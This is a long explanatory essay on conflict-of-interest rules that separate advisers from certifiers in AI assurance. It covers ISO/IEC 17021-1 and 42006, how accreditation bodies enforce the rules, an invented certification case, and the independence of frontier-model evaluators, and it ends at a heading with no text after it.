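# Keeping advisers and certifiers apart in AI assurance: conflict-of-interest rules and the external evaluation of frontier models

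## Advisers, certifiers and the bodies that accredit them

AI assurance means checking AI systems and the organisations that build or use them, and reporting the results to others. Consultants in this field help companies write AI policies, rank their systems by risk and train their staff. Auditors, certifiers and model evaluators examine what a company has done and report whether it is good enough. Many firms would like to sell both advice and assessments. That creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that helped to design a system has a reason to find it sound, and a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. Accountants and the firms that certify quality and safety management in factories have worked under rules about such conflicts for decades, and AI assurance has borrowed heavily from both.

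### From the standard to the certificate

People in the field sort assessments by who carries them out. An organisation that examines itself makes a first-party assessment, a customer that examines its supplier makes a second-party assessment, and someone who is neither the organisation nor its customer makes a third-party assessment. In ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for governing AI inside an organisation, ISO (2023) classes an internal audit as first-party even when an outside firm conducts it on the organisation's behalf. A consultancy that runs a client's internal audit therefore does not count as a third party in that audit.

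Certification is a third-party activity that involves several organisations. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish a standard. A company works to meet it and hires a certification body, which audits the company and then grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and confirms that it is competent and impartial. UKAS does this in the United Kingdom, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in the United States. Accreditation bodies accept one another's decisions under a mutual recognition arrangement. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, the yearly count of certificates worldwide, includes only those from certifiers accredited by a signatory to that arrangement.

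In AI certification, the client follows ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, a 2015 standard for certifiers of all types of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as a supplement with AI-specific requirements. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains accreditation in terms of these three standards, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* refers applicants to them. The client pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so each assessor is paid by the organisation it assesses.

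ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and ANAB opened its accreditation programme a month later, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. The AI-specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, were not published until July 2025 (IEC, 2025). IAF (2025), the accreditation bodies' forum, reported that Canada's accreditation body accredited its first AI certifier against a draft of those rules. It then had to move that certifier to the final text. A firm generally doesn't need accreditation to sell a certificate, so Sprinto's *Accreditation bodies for ISO 42001*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, urges buyers to check a certifier's status in official directories.

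### What the certificate covers

An AI management system, or AIMS, is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of the company's AI and choose controls to treat them; an annex to the standard provides a reference list of controls. Staff also separately assess how each AI system could affect people and society. The company then keeps records, monitors results, runs internal audits and management reviews, and corrects problems.

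Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply the standard. Each sets its own AI objectives, and the text deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes. Two companies that accept very different levels of risk can therefore both earn the certificate, provided each has a working system for deciding what it will tolerate.

Auditdata (2026), a Copenhagen company, holds a certificate that illustrates what the buyer gets. It covers the use of AI in software development, consulting services and internal processes, in line with a dated "Statement of Applicability", the company's list of the controls it applies. The certifier finished its site audit on 2 April 2026, decided on certification a week later, and must return for a surveillance audit within a year. Auditdata may tell customers that it governs AI according to the standard, but the certificate prohibits using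 it to label products, processes or services.

Testing a model is different from certifying the company that makes it. A tester gives the model tasks, or attacks it, and records how it behaves, such as whether its answers are biased or whether it will help someone break into a computer network. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026), a report on a maker of biometric access controls, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI, not how well a given product performs. A certified company could therefore make a face reader that fails on some faces, so long as the company has a process for finding and handling such failures. One firm can do both kinds of work. BSI, Britain's national standards body and also a certifier, offers a separate service that examines algorithms, models and datasets directly (UK government, *Trusted third-party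 AI assurance roadmap*, 2025).

In an audit of legal compliance, the auditor compares a developer's conduct with its statutory duties, which may include following a safety plan that the developer wrote. A developer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still breach those duties. It could also ignore a duty to report incidents even though its model passed every test.

### Four threats to impartiality

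Impartiality means judgement free from bias and from commercial or other pressure. Independence is narrower and means having no ties, such as ownership, employment or advisory work, that could threaten impartiality. Training slides on ISO/IEC 17021-1 from IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, list four threats to impartiality, which are also used in accountancy.

A self-review threat arises when an assessor judges its own earlier work and may go easy on it. For example, a consultancy might draft a bank's AI risk assessment, and its audit arm might later have to decide whether the assessment is adequate. If it were not, the auditors would have to tell the bank that their own firm had done a poor job.

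A self-interest threat exists when the assessor's income, job prospects or holdings depend on a favourable result. An evaluation firm that earns half its revenue from one AI developer faces this threat, as does an evaluator who hopes to work for that developer.

Familiarity develops more slowly and needs no bad intent. The assessor comes to trust the client's people and stops asking for evidence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko discusses embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access, with Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worried that auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks at the company would almost become friends with the people they ought to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for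 cultural capture."

Intimidation covers open or hidden pressure on the assessor. A developer might let an evaluator know that it would lose early access to the next model if it published a harsh report. For an evaluator whose whole business is testing new models, losing access could matter more than losing a fee.

Only the self-review threat requires the assessor to have done earlier work for the client. The others can affect a firm that has never given advice, and the IAS slides treat the client's payment for certification as a threat in itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems, but the ban does not change the fees clients pay them for certification. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, links the ban to the risks of self-assessment and of acting out of self-interest.

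### Who sells what

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employing 12,572 people and contributing £1.01 billion in gross value added to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, though a government study the year before had found just 17. Another 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were in-house adopters of AI. The largest group, 225 firms or more than two in five, consisted of AI developers. BSI (2025) cited the number of developers in the market as a reason for concern about independence and rigour.

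These figures are uncertain. The 2025 roadmap repeats the total of 524 but also puts the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, so the count depends a good deal on who qualifies. The forecasts vary even more. In November 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later the government said it could exceed £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption came down.

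DSIT sorted what the firms sold into two groups. One was advice, training and procedural help, and the other was technical tools for assessing AI systems. It found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. It also cited a finding from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, that larger providers tended to sell a full audit "with bespoke recommendations". An accredited certification body could not sell this combination of audit and advice to a company it certifies, because company-specific advice counts as consultancy.

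Accredited certification has grown since then. UKAS gave its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to BSI, which by March 2026 was also accredited by ANAB and RvA (BSI, 2026). DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars report accreditation by ANAB. UKAS has also accredited LRQA and, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026), ISOQAR. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) names Accredia as its accreditor. O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported in July that Aprio, an American accounting and advisory firm, had been accredited, which brings the count to at least eight. The total is probably well above that, since UKAS alone had seven certifiers close to accreditation in September 2025 and 12 more with applications in progress.

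Other providers work outside this chain. Accountants offer attestation, a formal opinion under professional standards on a subject or a claim by management. BSI understood in 2025 that the Big Four accountancy firms were launching AI audit programmes. Third-party evaluators such as Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, test models and usually hold no accreditation. Software companies sell tools for managing compliance, and some, such as Sprinto, also guide customers towards an auditor.

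Several of these firms do more than one job. BSI sells AI training courses, performance assessments, "pre-certification" and certification. As the national standards body, it also convened the British experts who contributed to ISO/IEC 42006. BSI has certified KPMG Australia. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced a certificate of its own, a partner said that the firm had gained practical experience it could share with clients facing the same questions. An adviser can therefore be a certifier's customer and perhaps send it new ones.

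Different firms can do the advising and the certifying. When Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company that makes carbon-accounting software, obtained its certificate in June, Deloitte had advised it and SGS certified it, so SGS did not have to judge its own advice. The certifier's fee remains a possible conflict of interest, as it does in nearly all certification.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

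For some years, demand for AI assurance came mostly from commerce. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes investors who want assurance evidence before they invest, insurers who consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams that write AI governance into contracts. A weak certificate in that setting mainly hurts the buyer who relied on it.

In 2026 legislators wrote audit duties for AI developers into law, and leading developers agreed in a White House accord to bring in outside auditors. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish, and their job would include confirming that a promised slowdown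 in AI development was real. Krywko pointed out, however, that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit of such a company involves.

The UK government acknowledged in its roadmap that the quality of AI assurance on sale was "currently unclear". It considered accrediting assurance firms, judged the market too immature for accreditation to deliver its full benefit, and chose to build up a profession first. The consortium responsible for this began work in June 2026, with a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. When the consortium launched, techUK could still identify no agreed competency framework or professional body. Developers were therefore promising independent audits without an agreed definition of who counted as independent.

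There are four competing approaches to managing conflicts of interest between advice and assurance. Certification practice bars a certifier from advising on the kind of system it certifies. Accountancy allows one firm to sell both advice and assurance, but limits what it may do for the same client and requires it to assess threats to its independence. Some third-party evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which relies on disclosing ties and securing the working conditions that an honest evaluation needs. Governments have begun to set rules on who may audit a frontier developer and on what terms.

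## The case for barring certifiers from giving advice

Certification practice rests on the view that safeguards can deal with some conflicts of interest but not others. If an auditor's brother works for the client, the certifier can send a different auditor. But if the certifier designed the system it is about to audit, sending someone else doesn't help much, because the whole firm has a stake in the result. The standards-makers concluded that a certifier must not do that kind of design work at all.

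ISO reached this position in stages. In 2001 its council asked its policy committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, to prepare common wording for the standards that testers, inspectors and certifiers follow. The part on impartiality became ISO/PAS 17001, a guide for people drafting standards. ISO (2005) called it "an unacceptable threat to impartiality" to assess something while also designing it or advising on it for the same customer. The guide's clauses were obligatory, recommended or suggested. The clause barring this combination was only recommended, so the drafters of a particular standard could modify it.

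The 2005 wording applied only to the same object and the same customer, so a firm following it could advise one company and certify another. The eventual ban for management systems was stricter. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not sell management-system consultancy to anyone.

### Why safeguards might not be enough

According to ISO (2015), the value of certification lies in the public confidence that an impartial and competent assessment creates, so a certifier has to appear impartial as well as be impartial. The customers, regulators and consumers who rely on certificates don't attend the audit. A firm that had advised a client could audit it fairly and still have no good way to prove that to them.

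Auditors also have a lot of discretion. They examine only a sample of what the client does, so, as ISO notes, an audit can't guarantee full conformity. If a certifier's own consultants wrote a client's procedure for approving new AI models, the auditor might spend an hour on it where an auditor with no ties to the consultants would have spent a day. The audit file would contain nothing false, so a colleague who reviewed it later would have trouble seeing what the auditor had passed over. Telling the public about the earlier advice wouldn't reveal that either.

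Advice also blurs responsibility. Under the standard, the client is responsible for meeting the requirements, and the certifier is responsible for gathering enough evidence to decide whether the client has met them. When an auditor finds a fault in a procedure that the certifier's consultants wrote, the client can fairly answer that it followed the firm's advice, and it may want a refund.

A firm that sells both services can have a motive to be too harsh as well as too lenient, and a ban removes both motives. Each fault its auditors find is a possible sale for its consultants, and a client new to the standard can't easily tell a real finding from a sales pitch.

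A ban is also easier to enforce than safeguards. An accreditation body can often learn from a price list whether a certifier sells consultancy. To judge whether internal barriers between consultants and auditors had worked, it would have to review individual audits and estimate what the auditors would have found if their firm had not also advised the client.

These are arguments from incentives, and ISO's 2005 guide contains no figures on how often advice had compromised an audit. The argument about appearances would hold even if advisers nearly always audited fairly, as long as outsiders had reason to doubt them, but the other arguments depend on how auditors behave in practice.

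### Bans and waiting periods in clause 5.2

ISO defines consultancy as "participation in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system" and gives two examples: producing manuals or procedures, and giving specific advice, instructions or solutions for developing a system. The definition excludes generic information, so a certifier may teach a course, explain what a requirement means, describe methods and tools, or share good practice that isn't confidential, provided it doesn't work out solutions for a particular client.

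Clause 5.2.3 imposes a general duty on certifiers to keep looking for threats to their impartiality, record how they eliminate or minimise each one, and have top management decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, the certifier must refuse the work. The clause's example is a wholly owned subsidiary that asks its parent for a certificate.

Later clauses set rules for particular cases. The table summarises these clauses from the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that applicants to NABCB, India's accreditation body, use to show how they meet each requirement.

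| Clause | Situation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4 | One certifier asks another to certify its certification activities | Forbidden |
| 5.2.5 | The certifier, another part of the same legal entity, or an entity under its control offers management-system consultancy | Forbidden, whoever the customer is |
| 5.2.6 | Any of those bodies offers internal audits | Forbidden for certified clients; at least two years must pass after an internal audit before the certifier certifies that system |
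| 5.2.7 | A body with a relationship to the certifier advised the client | At least two years must pass before the certifier certifies that system |
| 5.2.8 | The certifier outsources audits to a consultancy | Forbidden, though it may contract individual auditors |
| 5.2.9 | The certifier markets its work as linked with a consultancy's | Forbidden |
| 5.2.10 | A person who advised the client would work on its certification | At least two years must pass before that person takes part |

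The bans on consultancy and on outsourcing audits to consultancies have no time limit, and a certifier can't escape them by promising good safeguards. The waiting periods are less rigid. Each appears in the standard as "a recognized mitigation", which suggests that there could be others, although the same sentences use "shall", ISO's word for a requirement. A certifier relying on another measure would at least have to justify it under clause 5.2.3, and accreditors may not accept it. IAS's training slides, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016), omit the phrase about mitigation from their summary of clause 5.2.7 and present the two-year wait as a plain prohibition.

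The two-year wait seems to be a convention. ISO's 2005 guide left drafters to decide how long a former employee or adviser must wait before assessing the same object, taking into account how fast the sector was changing. All three of its examples used two years, but it did not show how that figure was reached. A wait is meant to give the client's staff time to revise what the adviser wrote, and the adviser time to become less attached to it.

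This could work differently in AI than in manufacturing. A developer may replace its models several times in two years and still use the same form to approve them. A management-system certificate concerns that form and the process around it, so rapid technical progress is a weak reason to shorten the wait. A better test would be whether the adviser's work is still in use, but that would be harder for a certifier to check than a date.

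A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must audit itself, and the certifier examines whether it does this properly. The rule on internal audits prevents a certifier from running those audits and then assessing its own work.

Clause 5.2.9, on marketing, covers ties that involve no shared ownership. A certifier may not suggest that certification would be "simpler, easier, faster or less expensive" if the client used a particular consultancy. If a consultancy makes the same claim about the certifier, the certifier must act to correct it. A consultancy might send a certifier 30 clients a year and tell all of them to expect a smooth audit. If the certifier failed several of them, it might not get the next 30, so it would have a reason to protect the consultancy's work even though it had given no advice itself.

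Clause 5.2.3 also requires a certifier to consult interested parties when it assesses risks to its impartiality, with no single interest predominating. These parties can include the certifier's own staff and clients, the customers of certified companies, trade associations, regulators and consumer groups. Many certifiers could meet the requirement with a committee, which might object to a tie that managers inside the firm had come to regard as normal. But the clause doesn't give the committee a veto, and the certifier's top management still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

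The last three clauses deal with unforeseen conflicts. A certifier must respond to threats that other people or organisations create (5.2.11), and everyone who could influence its certification work must act impartially (5.2.12). Staff and contractors must reveal any situation they know of that could present a conflict, and the certifier may then use those people only if it can demonstrate that no conflict exists (5.2.13).

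### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 keeps all of these rules and adds others. Clause 5.2.2.1 bars certifiers from consulting for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management.

This adds to a general ban on management-system consultancy because the definition in ISO/IEC 17021-1 exempts information on aspects of management that the audited system doesn't cover. A certifier might have claimed that privacy advice was exempt because it had nothing to do with the AI management system it was auditing. In practice the two overlap. A company that trains a model on patient records will probably treat a leak of those records as both a privacy risk and an AI risk, so whoever advised it on privacy has also helped shape how it handles the AI risk.

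The clause gives as examples a "data protection check" and acting as an external data protection officer (an outsider who oversees a company's compliance with privacy law). A firm could sell either without thinking of it as management-system consultancy. The additional ban applies only to the certifier's own ISO/IEC 42001 clients, so it doesn't stop a certifier from acting as data protection officer for other companies.

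Clause 5.2.2.3 gives examples of what a certifier must not do. A certifier may not give company-specific advice as a consultancy service, or recommend specific solutions for the management system, for AI systems or for AI-specific processes, services and products. It also may not carry out activities that lead to forbidden advice or that justify a shorter certification audit. Otherwise a certifier could sell a client a practice audit that lists the faults to fix, then shorten the certification audit and charge less for it.

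The same clause forbids a certifier from doing internal audits for a client it is to certify, even if it calls the audit an inspection or an assessment. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets a certifier certify a client two years after auditing it internally, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't mention this wait here. It is unclear whether the wait still applies or whether the AI rule is meant to be absolute.

Clause 5.2.2.2 lists activities that a certifier may carry out without creating a conflict. The certifier's staff may lecture at courses open to the public, using only generic and publicly available information. A client's in-house courses aren't on this list, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows any course with generic content. They aren't on the list of forbidden activities either, so a certifier that taught one would have to show that it had given no company-specific advice.

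A certifier may also do preparatory work before the audit, but only to determine the scope of the certificate and the client's readiness. For instance, an auditor could tell a company that it wasn't ready because senior managers had never reviewed the AI management system, but couldn't then write the agenda for that review. A buyer who sees a "gap analysis" or "pre-certification" service on a certifier's website needs to know whether it involves assessing readiness or giving advice, because the name doesn't make that clear.

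### One client and three ties

An invented case shows how the clauses apply together. A company makes software that decides which X-rays a radiologist should read first. In September 2026 it applies to Larkfield Certification for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Larkfield Advisory, part of the same group, finished writing the company's AI risk procedure in March 2026. Larkfield Certification would like to use a freelance auditor who also advised the company but stopped 18 months ago. The company heard about Larkfield from its compliance software vendor, which receives a commission for each customer it refers.

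The effect of the group's advice depends on how the group is organised. If the two Larkfields are departments of one legal entity, clause 5.2.5 bars that entity from selling this consultancy to anyone while it acts as a certifier, even if it waits before certifying the client. The same is true if Larkfield Certification owns and controls Larkfield Advisory.

Now suppose a parent company owns Larkfield Advisory and Larkfield Certification as separate legal entities. Larkfield Advisory isn't part of the certifier, and the certifier doesn't control it, so on a plain reading clause 5.2.5 doesn't apply. Clause 5.2.7 does, because the X-ray company took advice from a body with a relationship to the certifier. Larkfield Certification would have to wait until March 2028 to certify the X-ray company, which would presumably go to another certifier. Larkfield Advisory could continue to advise companies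 that its sister company doesn't certify. A group can therefore own both businesses, provided they are separate legal entities and it doesn't sell both services for the same management system within two years.

The legal separation leaves some threats in place. The parent still profits from both companies and could reward managers for passing customers between them, which Larkfield Certification would have to address under clause 5.2.3. The shared name is also awkward, since clause 5.2.9 forbids marketing the two services as linked and ISO's 2005 guide mentioned branding as a possible threat. A slogan such as "Larkfield, from first policy to final certificate" would clearly break clause 5.2.9.

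ISO/IEC 42006 makes the sister company's position less clear. Suppose Larkfield Advisory had written no procedures and had only served as the company's external data protection officer. Larkfield Certification couldn't provide that service to its own client, but clause 5.2.2.1 is addressed to certification bodies and doesn't repeat the wording about related bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1. An accreditor might apply the two-year wait anyway, or might leave the matter to the certifier's own risk assessment.

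The freelancer's case is simpler. Larkfield Certification may contract individual auditors, but this one is six months short of the two years required by clause 5.2.10. The clause also covers other certification activities, so the firm can't have the freelancer review the audit report instead. The wait applies to the person, so Larkfield can appoint someone else and go ahead. But if the freelancer trades through a consultancy company that has a contract with Larkfield, an accreditor could regard that company as a related body under clause 5.2.7, and Larkfield itself would then have to wait.

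If the software vendor's staff write AI policies for customers, they are producing procedures, which is consultancy, and any joint marketing with Larkfield is forbidden. If the product only stores documents and sends reminders, the vendor isn't a consultancy and clause 5.2.9 barely applies to it. The commission is a threat in either case. A note to clause 5.2.3 lists payments for referring new clients among the possible sources of threats, but clause 5.2 doesn't ban them.

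The commission is probably the hardest of the three ties to manage, because no waiting period applies to it. The vendor wants its customers to pass, since a customer that fails may blame the software. The vendor can then send future referrals to whichever certifier turns down the fewest of its customers.

### Scarce experts and unhelpful audits

Critics of the ban can point out that it wastes expertise. An auditor who has seen how 20 companies handle AI incidents knows which procedures tend to fail. Under the ban, the auditor can tell the 21st company that its procedure is inadequate but can't design a better one. The company must hire a consultant who may know less, and pay that person to learn its systems from scratch. The added cost will be hardest on small companies. Meanwhile, a fault that the auditor already knows how to fix may remain.

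An audit under the AI rules requires broad expertise. The NABCB checklist requires every auditor on the team to be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing principles. The team as a whole must understand the client's technical field, such as computer vision, and how the client uses it, for example in healthcare. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The people who review the report, decide on the certificate and hear appeals need relevant knowledge too. According to a note to ISO/IEC 42006, one person might not have all the necessary skills.

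Certifiers must also hold insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportional to the turnover of the clients they audit. This could be expensive for certifiers of the largest AI developers. If only a few big firms can afford it, each rule that disqualifies a firm will leave those developers with noticeably less choice.

The standards-makers reply that an audit can be useful without becoming consultancy. A note to clause 5.2.2.3 allows certifiers to identify opportunities for improvement that become evident during an audit, as long as they don't recommend specific solutions. They may also explain their findings and clarify requirements. An auditor could tell the X-ray company that its records don't show who approved the last three changes to the model, and that this makes errors hard to trace. Telling it to buy a certain tool and put the head of data science in charge of approvals would be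 consultancy.

An auditor may share non-confidential good practice, but this is hard to separate from giving advice. If an auditor remarks that many companies log approvals automatically, an alert client will hear a recommendation. The client still has to choose the solution and make it work, so at the next audit the certifier will be judging the client's decision. The self-review threat is therefore much smaller than if the auditor had designed the process.

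The ban also wastes less expertise than it first appears to. A certifier cannot sell consultancy, but an independent expert can advise one company and audit another as a contractor, provided the expert does not do both for the same client within two years. A client that one certifier has to turn away can approach another.

The ban's drawbacks therefore seem tolerable for management systems, but they would probably be greater for technical testing. According to ISO's 2005 guide, over-familiarity was harder to manage in laboratories and product certification because few people had the very specific expertise the work required. The same is probably true of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who wanted to extend the certifiers' ban to model evaluators would need to show that enough qualified evaluators would remain.

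### What the rules leave open

The largest gap is technical safety work. A firm that attacks a model to find its weaknesses isn't helping to establish a management system, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't class the work as consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from recommending specific solutions for their clients' AI systems, such as retraining a model in a certain way. But if a certifier only measures and reports how often a model helps with a cyberattack, clause 5.2.2 doesn't clearly forbid it, unless an accreditor decides that the test takes the form of an audit.

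The test could still create a conflict. If the client used the result as evidence that its risk controls worked, the certifier's auditors would later have to decide whether to trust their own firm's measurement. Under the general duty in clause 5.2.3, the certifier would have to judge how serious the threat was. It would face a similar question if it helped a developer decide which test results should delay a model's release, because the developer may write this seemingly technical advice into the procedures that the certifier audits.

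The rules also apply only to certification bodies that work under these standards. An evaluator that issues no management-system certificates can test a developer's model and advise on how to fix it without breaking the rules. Audits of legal compliance are also outside ISO/IEC 17021-1, according to *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), a July briefing by the Japanese Standards Association on CASCO's work. It reported a proposal that the certification industry move into such audits, which would require new rules such as official registration of auditors and a common code of ethics. Some people involved feared that moving hastily into this riskier work would damage trust in the existing schemes.

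The standard treats client fees more lightly than advice. It lists the threat from fees in its statement of principles, which accreditors can't enforce on its own. Clause 5.3.2 requires a certifier to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but sets no limit on the share of income that may come from one client. Clause 5.2 also sets no waiting period for an auditor who leaves to work for a company they have audited.

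A revision of ISO/IEC 17021-1 could fill some of these gaps, but none was visible by the summer of 2026. ISO last confirmed the standard in 2020. Between 15 October 2025 and 4 March 2026, national members voted on whether to keep, revise or withdraw it, according to the ballot list of ТК 079, the Russian committee that takes part in CASCO's work. In June 2026 ISO listed the review as closed and the 2015 edition as still current. JSA's July briefing described recent or continuing revisions of the standards for inspection bodies, product certifiers and certifiers of persons, but not of this one.

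CASCO and the AI subcommittee are also developing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for schemes that assess AI systems themselves. JSA expects such schemes to combine management-system certification with other assessments, including product certification. A firm might then audit a developer's procedures and assess its model under the same scheme, and the drafters would have to decide how much of the technical work the ban on advice should cover.

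## How accreditation bodies apply the ban

Certifiers run their own impartiality checks day to day. Accreditation bodies examine whether those checks work and decide what clause 5.2 means when its wording is ambiguous. How closely a certifier may work with consultants therefore depends a good deal on how its accreditor reads the rules and what it can find out.

### From paperwork to the witnessed audit

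An assessment starts with documents. On NABCB's April 2026 form for AI certifiers, the applicant names the manual, procedure or form that addresses each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's assessors then mark "yes" or "no" and add comments, with room for two rounds of replies. For the two-year wait, an applicant might cite a form on which its auditors list their former clients. At this stage the assessors see the certifier's stated procedures but learn little about whether it follows them.

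Next they look at the certifier's records. ACCREDIA has published a table of 36 possible conflicts, in force since June 2020, with a method of checking for most of them. Its assessors read the balance sheet for income from other services, look up the certifier's owners in the company register, and examine audit assignments and auditors' declarations that they have no conflict. They also monitor websites for joint advertising with consultants.

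Assessors then watch the certifier's auditors at work. When IAS (2026) accredited the American certifier Thoropass Certification in August, the steps it listed included a review of the certifier's management system, an on-site assessment of its processes and observation at client sites. Watching an audit is the accreditor's best chance to notice an auditor moving from explaining a fault to designing the remedy. But auditors know they are being watched and will probably be careful that day. IAS requires certifiers to treat all clients as they did during the assessment, though it can check this only by sampling.

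IAS accreditation runs on a four-year cycle with periodic assessments. When assessors find a fault, the certifier usually gets a chance to correct it, and UKAS normally allows 30 days. When certifiers had to adopt new privacy standards, UKAS planned to review documents remotely and visit a head office only if it had significant concerns that ordinary corrections couldn't settle (*Transition Arrangements for Privacy Information Management Systems*, 2026). For more serious failures, an accreditor can suspend, withdraw or narrow the accreditation.

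### What the assessors can miss

ACCREDIA acknowledges that these checks are limited. It bars a certifier from certifying a company for two years after the certifier's staff have served as the company's data protection officer. But it considers such work "almost impossible" to find in the accounts that certifiers make available, so it depends on other evidence, such as an advertisement. It rates its checks on certifiers' shareholdings in their clients as not very effective. It doesn't investigate every auditor's shareholdings, because the work would be enormous and an auditor could easily transfer the shares to someone else.

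This weakens the argument that the ban is easier to enforce than safeguards. An accreditor can easily catch a firm that advertises consultancy, but advice that neither the firm nor the client mentions is about as hard to detect under a ban as under any other rule.

Remote work makes it harder to check that a certifier is separate from a consultancy. ACCREDIA checks during office visits whether a certifier shares premises with consultants. Thoropass Certification operates virtually, and its staff assign audit teams and make certification decisions online. For a certifier like this, assessors would have to look at who has access to which files and who reports to whom.

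### Who checks the accreditors

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another through regional associations. According to *International recognition*, a text from IAAC, the association for the Americas, an association can assess its members for international recognition only after the worldwide organisation has evaluated and recognised that association.

Until the end of 2025, two worldwide organisations dealt with accreditation, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories. On 1 January 2026 they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), or Global ACI, which launched its own recognition arrangement the same day. *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), from the Australian accreditor NATA, describes a single arrangement covering everything the two older ones had covered. Existing accreditations carried over. SAC, Singapore's accreditor, told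 its customers that theirs remained valid and recognised.

Peer evaluation gives an accreditor a reason to enforce the ban. An accreditor that let the certifiers it accredits sell advice could lose its recognition, and their certificates would then be less widely accepted abroad. However, the evaluators come from the same small profession, and an accreditor that judges another harshly may expect to be judged harshly in return.

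### Auditors who also consult

Many certifiers use freelance auditors who also work as consultants. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, has published several answers on such cases. The answers reflect the consensus of its certification committee and are meant to harmonise practice, but a national accreditor may still decide differently.

European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017) concerned an accreditor that had let certifiers certify companies that their own freelancers had advised, provided they disclosed the tie, sent a different auditor and informed their impartiality committees. The accreditor wanted to keep this practice and argued that the two-year wait in clause 5.2.7 covers advice from a related "body", whereas these consultants were individuals, and that the words "a recognized mitigation" allowed other safeguards. European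 Accreditation's committee replied that an individual with a consultancy company counts as a body, so the certifier must wait two years "or a similar mitigation" must be in place. This rejected the accreditor's first argument, at least for freelancers with companies, but partly accepted its second.

European Accreditation's *Question 33.15 Consultancy* (2017) also concerns one-person consultancies, this time where the auditor's company, not the auditor, had signed the contract with the certifier. The committee treated the consultancy as a company, to which the certifier should not outsource audits, rather than as a person working under the certifier's control. The ban doesn't cover a freelancer who contracts as an individual, but the certifier must still ensure that earlier relationships don't compromise the audit. The questioner had also seen a certifier audit a company while another of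 the certifier's freelancers was advising that company on the next edition of the same standard, but the committee didn't rule on that case separately.

European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019) dealt with freelance auditors who also have a job at a certified company, often as its quality or environmental manager. The questioner asked whether the certifier must refuse to certify the employer for two years or could just keep the auditor off that audit. The committee considered the threat significant but said it came from a person, not a related body. The certifier could keep certifying the employer if it appointed another auditor.

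The group that maintains ISO/IEC 17021-1 had received a similar question in September 2018, and the committee relied on its clarification. The group took "body" to mean an organisation, not an individual. It found it sufficient to keep freelancers away from clients they had advised, but not to have a colleague watch while they audited those clients. Where the conflict is unavoidable, such as in highly specialised fields with extremely few qualified auditors, the group said a certifier may look for another solution after evaluating the risks in detail.

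These answers make a freelancer's legal form important. A consultant who trades as an individual only has to stay away from former clients, but if the same consultant has a company, the certifier may be unable to certify those clients for two years. ACCREDIA partly avoids this result by letting certifiers give audit work to a freelancer who set up a company for tax or organisational reasons, even if the freelancer also consults. The outcome for Larkfield's freelance auditor, in the invented case above, could therefore depend on the accreditor.

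AI certifiers may want to use the exception for scarce expertise. They would find it hard to justify when certifying an ordinary software company, which now has enough certifiers to choose from. They would have a better case with a frontier developer, because few auditors understand how such a company works and some of those who do will have advised it.

### Referral fees, shared offices and security tests

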